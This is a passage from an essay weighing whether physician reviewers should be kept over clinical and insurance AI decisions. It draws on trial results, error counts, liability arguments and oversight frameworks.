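| | Average score |
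|---|---:|
| Physicians alone | 75% |
| Physicians first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physicians | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both ways of working clearly beat physicians alone. The 75% baseline comes from the first answers of physicians who later revised them, so part of their gain to 82% could be due to taking a second look. A second look doesn't explain the 85%, which comes from a different group.

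We can't tell from the trial whether the physicians made the AI's answers worse. The score for AI alone comes from only 30 responses and did not differ significantly from the others, and the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more between the two ways of working. Everett and colleagues call the results hypothesis-generating. When physicians revised their answers, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

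The physicians took part in the winter of 2024–25, and models have improved a great deal since. If a newer model scored 97% on its own, physicians would have less room to improve its answers and more room to make them worse.

Two of the experiments described earlier give stronger support for removing the reviewer, because we can count what would have happened if nobody had been able to change the program's answer:

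| | Dermatology questions | Lung pathology readings |
|---|---:|---:|
| Total | 736 | 5,264 |
| Program's errors that the doctor corrected | 31 | 26 |
| Program's right answers that the doctor spoiled | 67 | about 343 |
| Errors by the program alone | 92 | 120 |
| Errors by the doctor with the program | 128 | about 437 |

The doctors did better with the program than without it, but the program alone would have done better than both. In pathology, doctors using the program made more than three times as many errors as the program alone. These were test cases, and the count gives every error equal weight, but on these cases Emanuel and colleagues are right that adding a doctor increased errors.

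Instead of removing the doctor, a laboratory could send each disagreement between pathologist and program to a third reader, as breast screening programmes do. The pathologists were able to overrule the program by themselves. Adding a third reader could keep some of their corrections while losing fewer right answers.

Physician revision can also improve on AI alone. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, a small study at one hospital, 30 health professionals rated the medical validity of explanations written for end-of-life care. An estimated 85% of AI drafts revised by a physician got high marks, compared with 65% of texts by physicians alone and 53% by AI alone. The AI was no better than the physicians here, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining humans and AI improves performance in such cases.

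### From written cases to live patients

By the time a case is written up, someone has already done some of the doctor's work by questioning the patient, examining them and leaving out most of what didn't matter. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, objects that patients usually don't know which facts are important. He cites an Oxford experiment in which an AI gave much worse diagnoses when laypeople described a case to it than when it received the written case directly.

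*Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) includes a reply by Emanuel and Baker-Butler, who point out that the laypeople in the Oxford experiment were describing somebody else's illness. One participant described "the worst headache of my life" as a bad headache, which a person in that pain would be unlikely to do. They also cite a study of Google's AMIE, a program that interviews patients. Expert physicians rated it favourably for drawing out the patient's complaint in 97% of cases, compared with 50% for human doctors.

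The objection to the Oxford experiment is fair, but AMIE interviewed actors playing patients. The actors had learned the relevant facts and were ready to give them, whereas a real patient may be confused or may not trust anyone enough to mention drinking heavily.

A study by Zeltzer and colleagues comes closer to live care. In 461 real visits, an AI chatted with the patient and recommended treatment before a physician with access to those recommendations saw the patient. According to Emanuel and Baker-Butler, the physicians' recommendations were worse than the AI's. This is good evidence that AI can gather facts from real patients, at least in the kinds of visits studied. But the physicians may not have read the AI's recommendations, and the study compared recommendations rather than patients' later health.

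In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji says hospitals have spent decades improving measures such as adherence to guidelines, only to find that some of them had little effect on patients. He cites the Kenyan trial, in which the AI tool improved the records but did not clearly reduce treatment failures. He wants trials that measure patients' outcomes before AI replaces clinicians.

It is reasonable to demand evidence of how patients would fare before removing the human reviewer, but I know of no trial showing that patients do better when a rule requires a physician to approve each output. Anyone who would keep the reviewer until such evidence exists should also hesitate to call the reviewer a safeguard without it.

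The argument about missing facts is a good reason to keep a clinician who can question and examine the patient, but not to keep an insurer's physician who reads the same incomplete file as the software.

Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, share Bainbridge's worry that automation leaves people with the hardest cases and too little practice. They add that AI is least reliable on those cases. A hospital that removes the reviewer from one task should still plan for program failures.

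### A person who answers for the decision

When an insurer stops paying for a patient's stay in rehabilitation, the patient may want to know why and to explain something the file left out. Even a very accurate program might not satisfy those wishes, and for some people this is the main reason to keep a human reviewer.

In *Humans in the Loop*, the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price (2023) distinguish nine roles that people play in automated decision systems, only one of which is correcting errors. A person may also be there to take over if the system fails, to give reasons for a decision, to treat the patient with dignity or to bear responsibility. Sometimes a person is useful just for slowing the process, which may help the patient when an insurer is about to refuse care but hurt them when it is about to approve it.

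Crootof, Kaminski and Price criticize lawmakers for adding a person to make up for a machine's weaknesses without regulating how the two work together. They want lawmakers to decide which role the person should play and design the system accordingly. Many US coverage rules don't do this. These rules require independent judgement, which suggests the person is there to correct errors, but California also requires the refusal letter to the physician to include the responsible professional's telephone number, which has more to do with giving reasons.

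These other roles justify keeping the reviewer only if the reviewer actually performs them. A doctor who signed a denial in 1.2 seconds can't explain it to the patient except by repeating the software's reason. The medical director who refused the 91-year-old's MRI may have had no authority to make an exception. Reviewers therefore need time, evidence and authority even if they aren't expected to improve accuracy.

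Responsibility is the hardest of these roles to get right, because people easily confuse answering for a decision with taking the blame for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how the human operator nearest to an automated system may take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. Elish argues that this protects the system and its makers, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

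A clinical reviewer can easily end up in that position. In an interview excerpted in Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter recalls Stanford law professor Michelle Mello asking whether it is fair to make the physician the human in the loop if the AI was right the last 20 times, then goes wrong, and the physician gets sued.

Twenty right answers in a row are weaker evidence of reliability than they seem, because a program that is wrong 5% of the time has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of producing them. But a physician can hardly be expected to distrust every output for months when only one in 20 is wrong, and the prevalence effect suggests that most people couldn't do so if they tried.

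The hospital, insurer or developer could be made liable for harm from an AI error that an ordinarily careful reviewer would have missed. That would place responsibility on organizations that can change the software or hire more reviewers. It would also give patients someone to sue if no clinician took part in the decision. According to a summary of the JAMA article published by epocrates, a medical reference service, regulation and liability rules currently assume human supervision, and insurers have no payment category for care without a clinician.

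The physician Vinay Prasad agrees in *JAMA essay argues that AI will be better than docs* that patients need human contact, but he doubts that it has to come from the specialist who now provides it. An oncology nurse with a good bedside manner could visit a patient at home while AI chooses the treatment.

This works for comfort and for many explanations. It works less well for exceptions, because the nurse who hears why a treatment is unsuitable must be able to change the decision, and anyone who can do that can also change a right decision to a wrong one. Suppose a program alone is wrong in 2% of cases and the same program with a reviewer is wrong in 3%. Having someone who can make exceptions would then mean 100 extra errors in every 10,000 cases. Many people would accept that for physiotherapy claims, where a mistake is usually reversible, but few would accept it for bleeding in the brain.

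*AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that second opinions can change a patient's treatment more often than the diagnosis, and that it isn't always possible to establish which opinion was better. If two treatments carry different mixes of risk and discomfort, accuracy is no reason to leave the choice to a program, or to a physician who never asks the patient.

Almost nothing is known about how well reviewers perform these other roles. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers often discussed accountability but rarely tested it. Researchers could start by checking whether patients who have been refused care reached the responsible professional, whether that person knew the file and whether anything changed.

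### Proof before relying on a reviewer

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks that requiring human review can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies require. A requirement that doesn't work still reassures the public, so agencies can adopt systems they would otherwise have had to defend, and agencies and suppliers can both blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

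Green therefore wants agencies, before using an algorithm for a decision, to justify using it at all and to produce evidence that any human oversight they propose will work. The public should then be able to review and approve the plan.

Green's claim about human ability is too strong if it applies to every design. Doctors in the dermatology and pathology experiments caught some of the program's errors, and separate checks by two experienced nurses cut misses by about half. Design matters enough that a general verdict on human oversight isn't much use to a hospital, though this also supports Green's demand for evidence about the particular arrangement.

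The claim that review rules give flawed systems legitimacy is harder to test. Insurers do answer criticism of their software by saying that AI doesn't make the final decision to deny care. But we can't observe what they would have done without the rules. They might have abandoned the software or used it to issue denials automatically. The rule still helped any patient whom a physician's review saved from a wrongful denial, even if it also reassured people too much.

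The most serious objection is that collecting evidence is expensive and slow. While a hospital collects it, its patients still depend on doctors who miss one breast cancer in eight. Small hospitals couldn't manage an audit as large as the one Amoei and colleagues propose. If only large companies could afford the evidence, smaller hospitals might have to trust the supplier's figures.

Testing reviewers need not be expensive. If a hospital planted 100 known errors and its reviewers missed 20, the 95% confidence interval for their miss rate would run from about 13% to 29%. That would be precise enough to expose a review process in which people approve almost everything, though not to distinguish a good reviewer from a slightly better one. Several hospitals with the same software could pool their results.

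Green's demand should also apply to unaided physicians. If a program's makers must prove that it is accurate before an insurer can use it, the insurer should also have to show how often its physicians are right without it. A regulator could compare both on the same randomly chosen files.

Gaube and colleagues judge human oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so appointing a qualified person isn't enough. A hospital would first have to say what it expects that person to do. The least demanding task is handover, in which someone takes control when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Error detection is more demanding, because the person must recognize a bad output that the system presents as normal.

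They provide a template for recording who does what. In their CT example, a senior radiologist audits decisions, safety officers watch for a decline in the program's accuracy, and the hospital records how much time people have to review outputs. Compliance staff provide further oversight and can require the developer to retrain the program. A regulator reading the completed template could quickly see whether anyone was responsible for noticing that the whole arrangement was failing.

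The framework doesn't say how low a miss rate must be, and Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions for effective oversight are still poorly understood. A hospital could fill in the template carefully and still have a reviewer who misses most errors, so it also needs results from its own reviewers.

### Disagreements about facts and about purpose

Wachter agrees with Emanuel that AI given well-chosen facts will often outperform doctors, and that doctors sometimes get in the way. He also expects AI to learn to make sense of messy real cases. He disagrees with Emanuel mainly about how much else doctors do and how long patients will value it.

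One argument for keeping doctors as reviewers compares them to doormen. People expected automatic doors to eliminate the job, but according to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, doormen also take in parcels, feed pets and listen to complaints, and luxury buildings still employ them. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone. Their reply holds only if keeping the doctor does lead to deaths, which is a question of fact.

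John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, mixes the two kinds of question in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). He says physicians have to be in the loop because health care is delivered to people, and he doubts that anyone with chest pain wants a language model to treat them in the emergency room. A trial could change patients' minds if they prefer a doctor because they think the doctor is safer, but not if they want a person with them when they are frightened.

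If a large trial in ordinary hospitals found that fewer patients died when a program worked alone than when a doctor could overrule it, Emanuel would remove the doctor from those decisions. Green would have the evidence he asks for but would still want public approval. Someone who thinks every patient is owed a person with the power to make exceptions could still object, but would have to say how many additional deaths they would accept to preserve that. If more patients died with the program alone, the case for removing the doctor would fail, and nobody would need to settle what other purposes the doctor serves.

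A trial would settle less in insurance, because people would first have to agree whether a right decision means following the insurer's criteria or meeting the patient's needs. The refusal of the $112 walker apparently did follow the insurer's criteria.
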